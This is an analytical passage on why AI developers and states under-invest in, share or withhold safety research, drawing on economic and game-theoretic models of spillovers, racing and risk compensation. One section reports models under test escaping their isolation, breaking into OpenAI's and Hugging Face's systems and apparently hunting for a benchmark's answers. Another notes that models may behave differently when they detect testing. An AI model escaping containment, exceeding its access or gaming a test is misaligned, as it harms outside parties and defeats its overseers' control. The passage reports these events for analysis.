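A published method can still be of little use elsewhere. Many interpretability tools are small programs trained on the internal activity of one model. A follower with a different model can read the paper about such a tool but has to train its own version, which takes computing power, access to the model's internals and someone who can judge the result. A government that can only send questions to a company's model can't use the tool.

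Leaders also don't publish all their safety research. They seldom report failed experiments, so followers repeat them, and they keep some other results private for security reasons. For example, a study of how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

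Some safety work also makes models more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. This makes the model's behaviour easier to control, but also makes it a better product. Testing has the same problem, because a technique for measuring the most a model can do can become a way of getting it to do more. Evaluators found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their systems.

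Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They think some safety work can be separated from capability, including tools that detect harmful content, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms. They consider much alignment research, and improvements in reliability, closely tied to capability. They put evaluation frameworks in both groups, depending on how sophisticated the frameworks are.

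This overlap makes a leader less willing to publish, which leaves followers less to borrow, but it also gives each developer a selfish reason to do the work. Work that makes the world safer without improving anyone's product is therefore the most likely to be neglected.

### What rivals might share

Bucknall and colleagues asked what could go wrong if rival states, such as the United States and China, worked together on safety. Their joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help one side catch up with the other, reveal secrets, or let a hostile partner do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

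They then looked at four areas of research. They judged two of them less challenging for cooperation:

- Verification covers ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. These methods mostly check what a party has already declared, though inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security as well.
- Protocols cover agreed procedures and definitions, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mainly write down what all sides already know.

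The other two, shared infrastructure and evaluations, looked harder. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train dangerous systems, and a good test of a dangerous skill lets anyone trying to build that skill measure their progress. Bucknall and colleagues still see some room for rivals to cooperate in these areas. They think that evaluation software like Inspect probably doesn't expose sensitive information, and that rivals could work together on tests for false or biased content.

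The paper ranks areas by risk and leaves their benefits to future work. A ranking by benefit could be quite different. A protocol is safe to share largely because it contains little that the other side doesn't know, and for the same reason it saves a follower very little research. Leaders often most want to keep the work that followers would most like to borrow, such as a better way of drawing out a model's hidden abilities.

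A leader may still give a rival something valuable if it gains from the rival's safety. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Sharing was easier because the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

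### Borrowing takes skill

Using a leader's research takes effort, even when the leader publishes it in full. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that a firm's research produces new results and also develops its ability to recognise, understand and apply the results of others. They called this ability **absorptive capacity**. If a firm has to do research to learn from its competitors, spillovers from their work can encourage its own research as well as discourage it.

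The worked example changes a good deal once this is included. Suppose that a follower doing r units of its own research can use a share r/(r + 5) of the leader's 100. With no research of its own it can use none of the leader's, with 5 units it can use half, and with 15 it can use three-quarters. Leaving the other followers aside, its payoff is

40 · ln(r + 100r/(r + 5)) − r

which is highest when r = 15. The follower therefore spends 15, where the simple model had it spending nothing. However much the leader spends, the follower never drops below about 12.

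These invented numbers show why a government with its own research team may still be relying on a leader. This follower would do 40 units of research if it were alone. Because it can use 75 units of the leader's research, it does only 15, so the leader's work has crowded out 25. An observer who saw the follower's institute publishing papers could easily miss this.

### Checking the leader's work

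A follower that accepts a leader's test results needs to know whether they are right, and judging this takes much the same skill as running the tests. The follower has to assess whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and whether the model had already seen the questions in training. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently, so even an honest and careful report can be wrong. A reader who has never run such a test has little chance of noticing these problems.

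Relying on one source also spreads its mistakes. Suppose a test for a dangerous flaw misses it one time in ten. If three states each run their own test, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three miss the flaw is one in a thousand. If two of them accept the third's result, that chance is one in ten. Real tests are never fully independent, because the teams read the same papers and often use the same software. An undetected scoring error in Inspect could now affect results from several governments and research groups at once.

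However, a tool with many users has more people looking for faults in it, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. This works only if enough users are able to find one. So the advice to pay the leader rather than copy it holds for inventing a method, but not for checking whether the method works. Checking benefits greatly from second and third attempts, provided that they don't all make the same assumptions.

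### If AI systems do the research

Developers increasingly use their own models to help with safety research and to supervise other models. If these models can run experiments with little human help, a follower with few specialists could rent them to supply some of the expertise it lacks. This seems like a way for followers to become more self-sufficient.

In the basic model, automating safety research need not make followers contribute more. If automation cuts the cost of research to a third for everyone, a follower will want a total of 120 instead of 40. But the leader will now want 300, so the follower will still add nothing. Followers would start to contribute only if their costs fell much further than the leader's. That could happen if their costs were higher to begin with, since a country with no alignment researchers has the most to gain from renting automated ones.

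Safety research also requires judging whether experimental results are real. A follower that relies on the leader's model for this gives up the skill it needs to check the leader. Methods developed on that model may also work best on it. The company that provides the model can raise its prices or withdraw access, and any blind spot in the model will carry over into the research of everyone who uses it.

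A follower could limit this dependence by running a model whose parameters are free to download, although such models are usually less capable than the best ones. It could also repeat important experiments with models from different developers. If a finding holds up only when the leader's model is used, the follower has good reason not to build on it yet.

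## Why competing developers under-invest in safety that helps rivals

Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, have two reasons to under-invest in safety research. They keep only part of the benefit of the research they pay for. Unlike the states in the earlier examples, they also often mind who else uses it, because a rival that gets the same research for free can use it to win customers.

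### Research that leaks to a competitor

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents the standard model of this problem. Two firms first decide how much research to do and then how much to sell. A unit of research lowers the firm's own cost of making each item by 1 and its rival's cost by β, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the spillover. Each extra unit of research costs more than the last. Safety research fits the model to the extent that it saves a company money on refunds, repairs, lost contracts and other costs of accidents.

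When one firm does another unit of research, its own costs fall by 1 and its rival's fall by β, the share of the benefit that leaks. The first firm's lower costs let it take some of the rival's sales, while the rival's lower costs help it sell more. A firm's sales respond twice as strongly to its own costs as to its competitor's, so the rival's sales change in proportion to 2β − 1. The research therefore hurts the rival if less than half of the benefit leaks and helps it if more than half does.

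Suppose the firms choose their research together but still compete for customers. They then take account of what each firm's research does to the other. If β is above 0.5, they do more research than they would separately. If it is below 0.5, they do less, because neither firm now spends money just to take business from the other. With one set of numbers (a − A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 4 in the paper's notation), each firm does the following amounts of research:

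| Share of the benefit that leaks (β) | Firms decide separately | Firms decide together | Best for firms and customers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 18.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 37.8 |

As the share of research that leaks to rivals grows from 0.2 to 0.8, firms working separately cut their research by a third, while the socially best level doubles. At 0.8, joint research closes only about 15 percent of the gap between the two, because the firms consider each other's profits but still ignore what customers gain from cheaper products. If the firms also agreed on how much to sell, they would do a little more research (14.1), but customers would get less of the product.

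In an erratum with the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) added that generic, early-stage research probably leaks more than the development of a particular product. In AI, a published method for detecting deception in models would have a high β, so joint research should raise spending on it. A filter that one company has tuned to its own chatbot would have a low β, and developers that coordinated such work might well do less of it.

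They also pointed out that cooperation can increase the spillover, up to β = 1 if the firms merge their laboratories. With the numbers above, two firms that would each do 11.4 units separately at β = 0.2 would each do 14.3 in a joint laboratory that shared everything. A shared laboratory would therefore increase research, whereas an agreement on budgets alone could reduce it.

The model covers only harm that costs the firms money. If a safety method mainly protects bystanders whom the firms don't have to compensate, it lowers neither firm's costs, so the firms have no reason to pay for it, separately or together.

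### A provider and its customers

Developers also sell their models to companies that build products on them, and these customers may reward safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, and it may have to pay a penalty.

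The model has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

At the third stage, an agency has a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider has left undone, just as the followers added to the leader's research.

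In this model, the provider doesn't pay for accidents, so it gains from safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer AI system. But it has already paid for safety training by the time it bargains with them, and each agency bargains only for itself. The provider therefore pays for all of the training but collects only part of its value to the agencies.

Suppose a provider supplies a model to ten agencies, and bargaining gives it half of what they gain from using the model. A unit of safety data costs 1, whoever collects it. The provider's data is less relevant to an agency than the agency's own, so n units of it do as much good as √n units of the agency's. Each agency wants the equivalent of 8 units of its own data. The total cost is lowest if the provider reaches 25 units, including one that the model starts with. Those 25 are worth 5 units to each agency, which then adds 3 of its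 own. But because the provider receives only half of the gains, it stops at about 6 units, which are worth 2.5 to each agency, and each has to add 5.5.

The chatbots end up equally safe in both cases, but the provider's under-investment raises the cost of safety training from 54 to about 60. Under-investment is more dangerous where the provider does all the safety training, because nobody else makes up for what it leaves undone.

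The agencies themselves invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry, because they only move between agencies. If the ten agencies offer fairly similar services (Tsoy's γ = 0.5), each gains four times as much from lowering its own costs as the industry does. If doubling the data also halves the cost of accidents, the agencies aim for a level of 8, while total profit would be highest at 4. The first row of the earlier table shows the same effect, where firms whose research leaks little do more of it when they compete.

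None of this means the agencies are too safe. Industry profit excludes effects on the public, and even Tsoy's main welfare measure, which includes customers' gains from the product, omits the harm accidents do to customers.

Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risk. It covers smaller errors, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, that become steadily rarer as developers collect more training data. The model has only one provider, so it is of little use for explaining free-riding between rival developers. Tsoy sketches an extension to several providers, but in it no provider's safety work helps the others.

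### How a weak safety rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a similar chain and finds that a safety requirement can make the final product less safe. In the simplest version, a developer builds a general-purpose model and one specialist adapts it for a particular use. Each can add safety, at a cost equal to the square of the amount it adds. The product earns revenue equal to its final level of safety. Suppose the two split that revenue equally.

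Without any rule, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety, bringing it to 0.5, and each earns a profit of about 0.19. If a regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, which is less than it already achieved, the developer can stop working on safety, because the law forces the specialist to supply the whole 0.4. The developer then earns half of 0.4, or 0.2, without spending anything, which is more than the 0.19 it earned before. The specialist's profit drops to 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

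In this example, a requirement below 0.375 changes nothing, and one just above 0.5 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this kind, there is always some weak requirement on the specialist alone that backfires if both parties get a share of the revenue.

They also found that requirements on both parties can make both better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each party's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Without these requirements, both stop early because half of the revenue from any extra work goes to the other party. The two parties might promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise.

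Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' use of quadratic costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. Two assumptions seem to matter most:

- **What the parties divide.** In the 2025 model they agree on shares of revenue in advance, so the developer can push safety costs onto the specialist without losing income. Tsoy's agencies bargain after the provider has invested, and the fee depends on what they gain after paying for their own safety training. A provider that leaves them more work therefore gets a lower fee.
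- **How the customer responds.** The specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, and makes up a larger shortfall only if the law requires it. An agency that is doing any safety training of its own tops up to its preferred level with or without a law, so a weak requirement gives the provider nothing new to exploit.

Real contracts probably include both kinds. A provider that sets a fixed public price and doesn't lower it when its customers' safety costs rise resembles the developer in the 2025 model. One that renegotiates with large customers is closer to the developer in Tsoy's model.

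### When one developer's accident harms them all

In Tsoy's model, each firm pays for its own accidents. But a serious accident at one developer could also hurt the others, by scaring customers away from AI in general or, in the worst case, by causing a catastrophe that affects everyone. Each developer adds to this shared hazard but counts only its own part of the loss.

Suppose an accident at any one of three developers would cost each of them 100. One developer can reduce its own yearly chance of an accident from 5 percent to 3 percent by spending 3. The lower risk is worth only 2 to that developer, so it doesn't spend the money. But it is worth 6 to the three developers together, so they would all be better off if they split the cost.

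Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how large such an effect could be. The paper studies speed rather than safety spending, so three labs choose how much of their computing power to put into making models more capable, while each spends a fixed 5 percent on safety. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Moving more slowly gives the labs more time to learn about safety before their models become very dangerous. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three stood to gain.

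Each lab asks whether another month of delay is worth it. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint gains would accept the delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the cost of waiting a month for the rewards. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard from its own research wants a cut three times as large, 0.75 points. It also fears losing a commercial prize to a faster rival, which raises the required cut to about 8.3 points. Gan's results, with each force removed in turn, are as follows:

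| What drives the labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hazard and the contest for the prize | 50% | 75% |
| The contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The racing labs get through the period in 18 months, whereas under the common rule it would take 69. How much of the gap in risk between the two comes from shared hazard depends on whether Gan removes the shared hazard or the contest first. Making each lab count all the hazard from its own research closes about 61 percent of the gap if the contest is still running, but only about 9 percent if the contest has already been removed. The two forces reinforce each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger will take three times as much of it for the same prize as a lab that counts it all.

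These numbers describe a scenario. Gan takes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose to spend 50 percent of their computing power on research. The speed at which the labs race is therefore an assumption. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and shared hazard accounts for slightly more than half of it, averaged over the two orders.

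Because the labs in the model can't choose their safety effort, it can't be used to estimate how much shared hazard reduces safety spending. There is still reason to expect a reduction, since a lab that counts a third of the hazard will undervalue work that removes it. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the racing labs' chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, even though they also speed up. Under a common rule, the same safety share gives a chance of about 4 percent.

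One lab's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. The labs would slow down if they all published their capability findings at once, because none could then get ahead. Gan warns that in practice publication is delayed and also reaches foreign rivals. The paper doesn't model races between states.

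Even the common rule is based on the labs' own interests and leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A rule that included this harm might slow the labs further.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for the answers to a test called ExploitGym.

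Hugging Face had to detect and contain an attack without knowing who was behind it. The intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the company had to work out whether they had also reached partner or customer data. It found no sign of tampering with its public models. It reported the attack to the police, and learned five days after its disclosure that the intruders were OpenAI's agents, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

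OpenAI's choices about how carefully to isolate its tests therefore affected a company that had no say in them. OpenAI would consider harm to Hugging Face only if it expected to pay compensation, lose business or face embarrassment, or if its staff cared about the harm itself. This case is smaller than the one in Gan's model because the damage was limited and fell mainly on two companies.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. This does not show that OpenAI neglected the risk because others would bear it. Companies also overlook risks that they would bear themselves, and these models broke into OpenAI's own systems as well. Showing that motive would require evidence that OpenAI had considered stronger isolation and rejected it because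 the benefit would go to others.

OpenAI also published a 37-page technical report, and at its request METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety group, published 91 pages of analysis (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI bore much of the cost of learning what went wrong, while its competitors can read both reports for free and fix the same weaknesses in their own tests.

### What a developer gains from its own safety work

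*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists several good selfish reasons a company can have to make its products safe. Customers who know that a product is unsafe will pay less for it or buy another. An accident damages the company's reputation and may lead to lawsuits and stricter regulation. If companies and customers knew all the risks and markets worked well, companies would spend the right amount on safety without special help.

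These incentives can be strong when customers notice safety problems. A bank can tell whether a chatbot invents account details or refuses harmless requests, and can switch to a competitor's if it does. Companies also compete to fix such problems, as Tsoy's travel agencies do. Fixing them protects a developer's own sales, so it has a reason to do the work even if it doesn't care about the benefit to the public.

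Askell and colleagues think the people who run and staff AI companies care about the effects of their products as well as profit. They treat companies as purely profit-seeking only to study a bad case. They also question how much a company gains by being first. A later entrant can learn from the first company's research and mistakes, and if that advantage is large enough, developers lose little by taking time over safety.

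The incentives weaken when customers can't judge the risk, which Askell and colleagues think is often the case for AI. A customer can test whether a model answers questions well, but not whether it will behave badly in a rare situation next year. Customers also have little reason to pay to protect other people. The paper's example is a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as its passengers.

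Liability can make a company account for harm to outsiders if courts can establish who caused it. In Tsoy's model, though, dividing existing liability between the provider and its customers doesn't change how much anyone spends on safety, because the provider passes its share on through higher fees. Adding new liability usually raises investment in safety, but it can also make AI less profitable and so reduce the money available for safety. A company also can't pay for more damage than its assets and insurance cover, so liability is weakest for the largest disasters.

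A company therefore has the strongest private incentive to fix frequent faults that annoy or harm its paying customers, and the weakest to prevent rare disasters that mostly harm other people. Methods for preventing those disasters would also be the most valuable to other companies.

### Why a developer may give its safety research away

Developers may want their rivals to be safer. If one company's chatbot fails to solve a problem, the customer can try another and see whether it does better. But if an AI agent does something dangerous, other developers will struggle to prove that theirs wouldn't, because such failures are rare. Some customers may then give up on AI agents altogether.

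In the example of three developers, the first declined to spend 3 on lowering its own risk because the reduction was worth only 2 to it. Suppose the same money buys a method that all three can use at no further cost. If the first developer publishes the method and the other two adopt it, their accident risks also fall by two percentage points each, which is worth another 4 to the first developer. Its total benefit is then 6, so the research is worth the 3 it spends.

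A developer's incentive to share a safety method depends on how a rival's accident would affect it. If customers blame only the company responsible, and its competitors each gain 50 by taking its business, then a developer that makes two rivals safer loses 2 in opportunities to take theirs. That cancels the 2 it gains from lowering its own risk, so it would rather keep the method to itself. If the method cost 3 to develop, it wouldn't develop it at all. The same developer may therefore publish work on disasters that would discredit the whole industry, but keep quiet about a technique that makes its own product more dependable.

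Askell and colleagues describe conditions that make cooperation more likely, and several appear in this example. Developers cooperate more readily if widespread carelessness would hurt them all, if they lose little when others don't reciprocate, and if nobody gains much by taking advantage of the rest. Trust also helps, because a developer needs some confidence that its rivals will use a safety method and contribute in return.

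Developers that are willing to share their research may still do too little of it. If the method costs 10 instead of 3, no developer will pay for it alone, although it is worth 18 to them together. They will develop it only if they split the cost, as with the testing facility that no state would build by itself.

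## How free access to safety methods can make a rival take more risk

When one of the three developers published its safety method, its rivals had fewer accidents because they adopted the method and changed nothing else. But a rival might instead respond by releasing a powerful model that it had held back as too dangerous. This would be **risk compensation**, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous.

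Suppose a company runs AI agents in ten hospitals, each with a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is about 18 percent. A safety method that halves the risk at each hospital would cut this to about 10 percent if the company stayed in ten hospitals. If it expands to 15, though, the chance falls only to 14 percent, and if it expands to 25, the chance rises to 22 percent. The expansion may still be worthwhile, since the extra hospitals also benefit from the agents.

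A free-rider uses a leader's research to save money on its own. The hospital company may not have saved anything. It might spend as much on safety as ever and simply run more agents. Making it pay its share of the research would cure free-riding, but it wouldn't stop the expansion, and better research might even speed it up. (Risk compensation also differs from moral hazard, where people take more risk because somebody else will bear the harm.)

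### A gift that backfires

Another hypothetical example shows how a safety method can make its inventor less safe. A state has two versions of an AI system for planning military operations. The cautious version has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would do 100 units of harm to this state and another 100 to its rival. The powerful version has a 20 percent chance, but its extra capability is worth 10 units to the state. The additional risk raises the state's expected harm by 18 units, which is more than the benefit, so it uses the cautious version.

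The rival now publishes a method that lowers the powerful version's risk to 11 percent. The expected loss from the added risk is now only 9, so the state switches to the powerful version. The chance of disaster rises from 2 to 11 percent, even though the method nearly halved the powerful version's risk. The state is 1 better off, while the rival that paid for the research is 9 worse off, before counting what it loses by facing a stronger opponent.

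A method that cut the powerful version's risk to 1 percent would have made both states safer. The same method also improves safety if the states are more hostile, so that the extra capability is worth 30. The recipient then uses the powerful version even at 20 percent risk, and the method lowers the chance of disaster from 20 to 11 percent. A modest improvement in safety is therefore most likely to raise the chance of disaster when fear of an accident had kept the recipient from using the powerful version.

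### A race between two states

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model this choice in a race between two states for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's understanding of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and both states know both levels. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk. In each round, the states decide at the same time whether to use the technology and which version to use. A state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. If nobody wins or causes a disaster, each state may learn enough to move up a level before the next round.

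If there is a disaster, each state loses 1. Otherwise, the winner of the race loses nothing, and the loser loses e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between them. Because e is below 1, both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

In the paper's main examples, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Each has a 25 percent chance of moving up after a round. Using a version one level below a state's limit carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. The paper plots how the overall danger changes with the risk of the most powerful version, and solving the model with the same settings gives these figures:

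| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | Chance that the race ends in disaster, enmity 0.3 | Chance that the race ends in disaster, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

When enmity is 0.6, both states use their most powerful version in every row, so safer technology always helps. When enmity is 0.3 and the risk is 25 percent, neither state uses the technology while one is behind, and they use only the weaker version if they draw level. Below a risk of about 20 percent, they would use the most powerful version if they drew level, and below about 17 percent they use it from the start. Cutting its risk from 25 to 16 percent therefore makes a disaster about four times as likely for the less hostile states. Even at 6 percent, they are in slightly more danger than at 25 percent.

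These results are a best case because, where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk. Real states might settle on a worse one. Lower enmity never increases the danger in the model, so the results are not a reason to want rivals to be more hostile.

### When a laggard cuts corners

To see why a state takes a risk at all, suppose that two states are level and both wait. Each has an even chance of winning in the end, so each expects to lose e/2. If one tries a version that has a probability p of ending the race, whether by victory or disaster, and a probability d of disaster, its expected gain is

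p · e/2 − d

It therefore tries the version if p · e exceeds 2d. If d is 1 percent and p is 50 percent, the threshold is an enmity (e) of 0.04.

A laggard faces a higher risk of disaster because it understands its technology less well. It waits if enmity is moderate or its technology is too crude to have much chance of winning, so the danger rises when it catches up and starts to compete. But a more hostile laggard whose technology might work will use it early, since it expects to lose otherwise. In that case, the danger can fall when it catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The leading state may also take more risk, hoping to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

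A leader can therefore make a mistake by withholding safety research or by sharing it. A hostile and capable laggard may use a system it doesn't understand if the leader withholds the research. Sharing it with a laggard that has no realistic chance of winning may help that laggard become capable enough to gamble.

The main results hold with more than two states, and when an accident mainly harms the state that causes it. During the Second World War, for example, the paper notes that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people as the armed forces rapidly adopted new aircraft. The results also largely hold when no level of knowledge is completely safe. However, in the model, the speed of research is fixed and states can't choose how much to spend on safety. The model shows that risk compensation can reverse the benefit of a safety method, but not how often this happens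 with AI.

### When safety research keeps advancing

Safety research usually continues after a method is published, and later advances might catch up with the extra risk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention.

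Each company in the model chooses at every moment how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a fixed speed g, which is between 0 and 1. If either company goes above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

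The companies can race at full speed forever, or they can advance together no faster than safety research allows, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters threaten companies that race. Fudenberg and Koh average a changing hazard into a single figure.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
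- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.
- Between those limits, either can happen.

If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.8, and the hazard is the same however far above the safe level the companies go, the limits are 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.5, companies that start at the safe level can keep pace with each other and face no danger. If a new method cuts the hazard to 0.1, risk compensation leads them to race instead, and the chance of disaster over the next ten units of time is 63 percent.

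Faster safety research has the opposite effect. Of the two equilibria, racing and pacing, only racing is possible with a hazard of 0.3 and a g of 0.5. Both are possible when g is 0.8, and only pacing is possible when it is 0.9. Companies that wait for safety research give up less at the higher values because they can grow almost as fast as companies that race. A method that lets developers build more capable systems safely may therefore encourage restraint, while one that only limits the damage from going too far may encourage racing.

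Faster safety research doesn't end racing by itself. In the range where either outcome is possible, a company can't bring about pacing just by slowing down, because its rival may keep going. In one of the paper's examples, a company that lets a racing rival catch up earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. If the hazard starts at zero and rises as companies go further beyond the safe level, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the companies can, because they then exceed the safe level too slowly for the danger to deter them.

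Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that speeds up on an unreleased model can build a lead before its rival notices, a lead that grows the longer the model stays hidden. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could reveal such progress sooner. At an intermediate hazard, earlier disclosure can be enough to make pacing possible.

Nobody pays for safety research in this model, and both companies benefit from it equally. The model can show how companies might behave as the technology becomes safer, but not whether sharing a method reduces anyone's safety budget.

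### Knowledge in return for restraint

A leader can also offer its knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states trying to develop transformative AI. Research costs money and produces useful discoveries, but it can also cause failures that harm both states. The leading state can offer to share one older discovery each time it makes a new one, as long as the other state does no research of its own. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing.

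The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is sure to win the race. Both suffer fewer failures, since only the leader is experimenting and it shares discoveries it has already tested. The laggard looks like a free-rider if judged only by its research budget, but it has given up its chance to win.

Whether the leader and the laggard both accept the deal depends on the size of the gap between them. In one of the paper's examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather try to overtake the leader, and if it is three or more behind, the leader isn't worried enough to share. Both accept only when the gap is two. In other cases a large gap doesn't prevent a deal, either because the laggard gives up anyway or because the leader is keen to avoid the failures the laggard would cause.

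Paying the laggard not to compete can fail where sharing knowledge works. A laggard that accepts cash falls further behind, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal at the start. Sharing keeps the gap constant, so the laggard could always resume the race if the leader cheated. The leader also has to share the knowledge gradually, because a laggard that received it all at once could keep racing.

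Such deals can hold even when monitoring is poor. When Stafford and Trager let the laggard do research in secret, the deal still held in some cases, particularly where the transformative discovery was far off or failures did a lot of harm. They also found workable deals when the laggard couldn't see what the leader had discovered. But each version of their model hides only one state's activity, and they expect real agreements to need some way of detecting large-scale cheating.

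Their historical example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. Several countries that could have built a bomb objected, and the final treaty guaranteed them access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

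The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty isn't the only reason countries have held back from building nuclear weapons, since some were also protected by a nuclear-armed ally. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely, but also that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. Help given in return for a promise not to build weapons can still give a country the skills it needs to build them.

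The deal in Stafford and Trager's model covers useful technical knowledge in general, and the model doesn't include investment in safety. A safety method alone may be worth too little to persuade a rival to give up a race, unless the rival needs the method to use its best systems.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States gave the Soviet Union a narrower kind of help when it shared designs for Permissive Action Links, which are locks against unauthorised detonation. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons ready for use, so the locks were unlikely to lead it to deploy weapons it had been holding back. They also did little to make the weapons more powerful.

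The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has compared this decision with later US decisions not to share such locks with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan after 2001. He puts much weight on how complicated the technology had become since the early designs. Helping another country fit an advanced lock could require close work between the two countries' weapons experts, which might reveal either side's warhead designs. Governments were more willing to allow this where their scientists had already learned to work together.

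Risk compensation is another possible argument for refusing to share safety technology. A country that stores its warheads in pieces because it fears theft might assemble and disperse them once it has reliable locks. Whether the locks reduced the danger would depend on how the country had stored its weapons before.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also concludes from the Soviet case that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. For AI, it suggests starting with risk management and incident reporting rather than technical methods. Bucknall and colleagues similarly judged protocols less risky to share.

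Contact between experts can also outlast official cooperation. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to civil nuclear safety and security and was eager to learn from the United States. The two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago. Strategic competition has since derailed their official work in this area, but experts from both sides met at the centre in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), which helped host the talks.

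### What a leader should share

A leader should share a safety method freely when its rival already uses the systems that the method makes safer. The rival may still use them more widely, as the hospital company did, but it isn't giving up a more cautious version to do so. The leader should also share a method that removes nearly all of the danger, or one that improves a less powerful system that the rival might choose instead of a riskier one. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes work on less powerful systems for that last reason.

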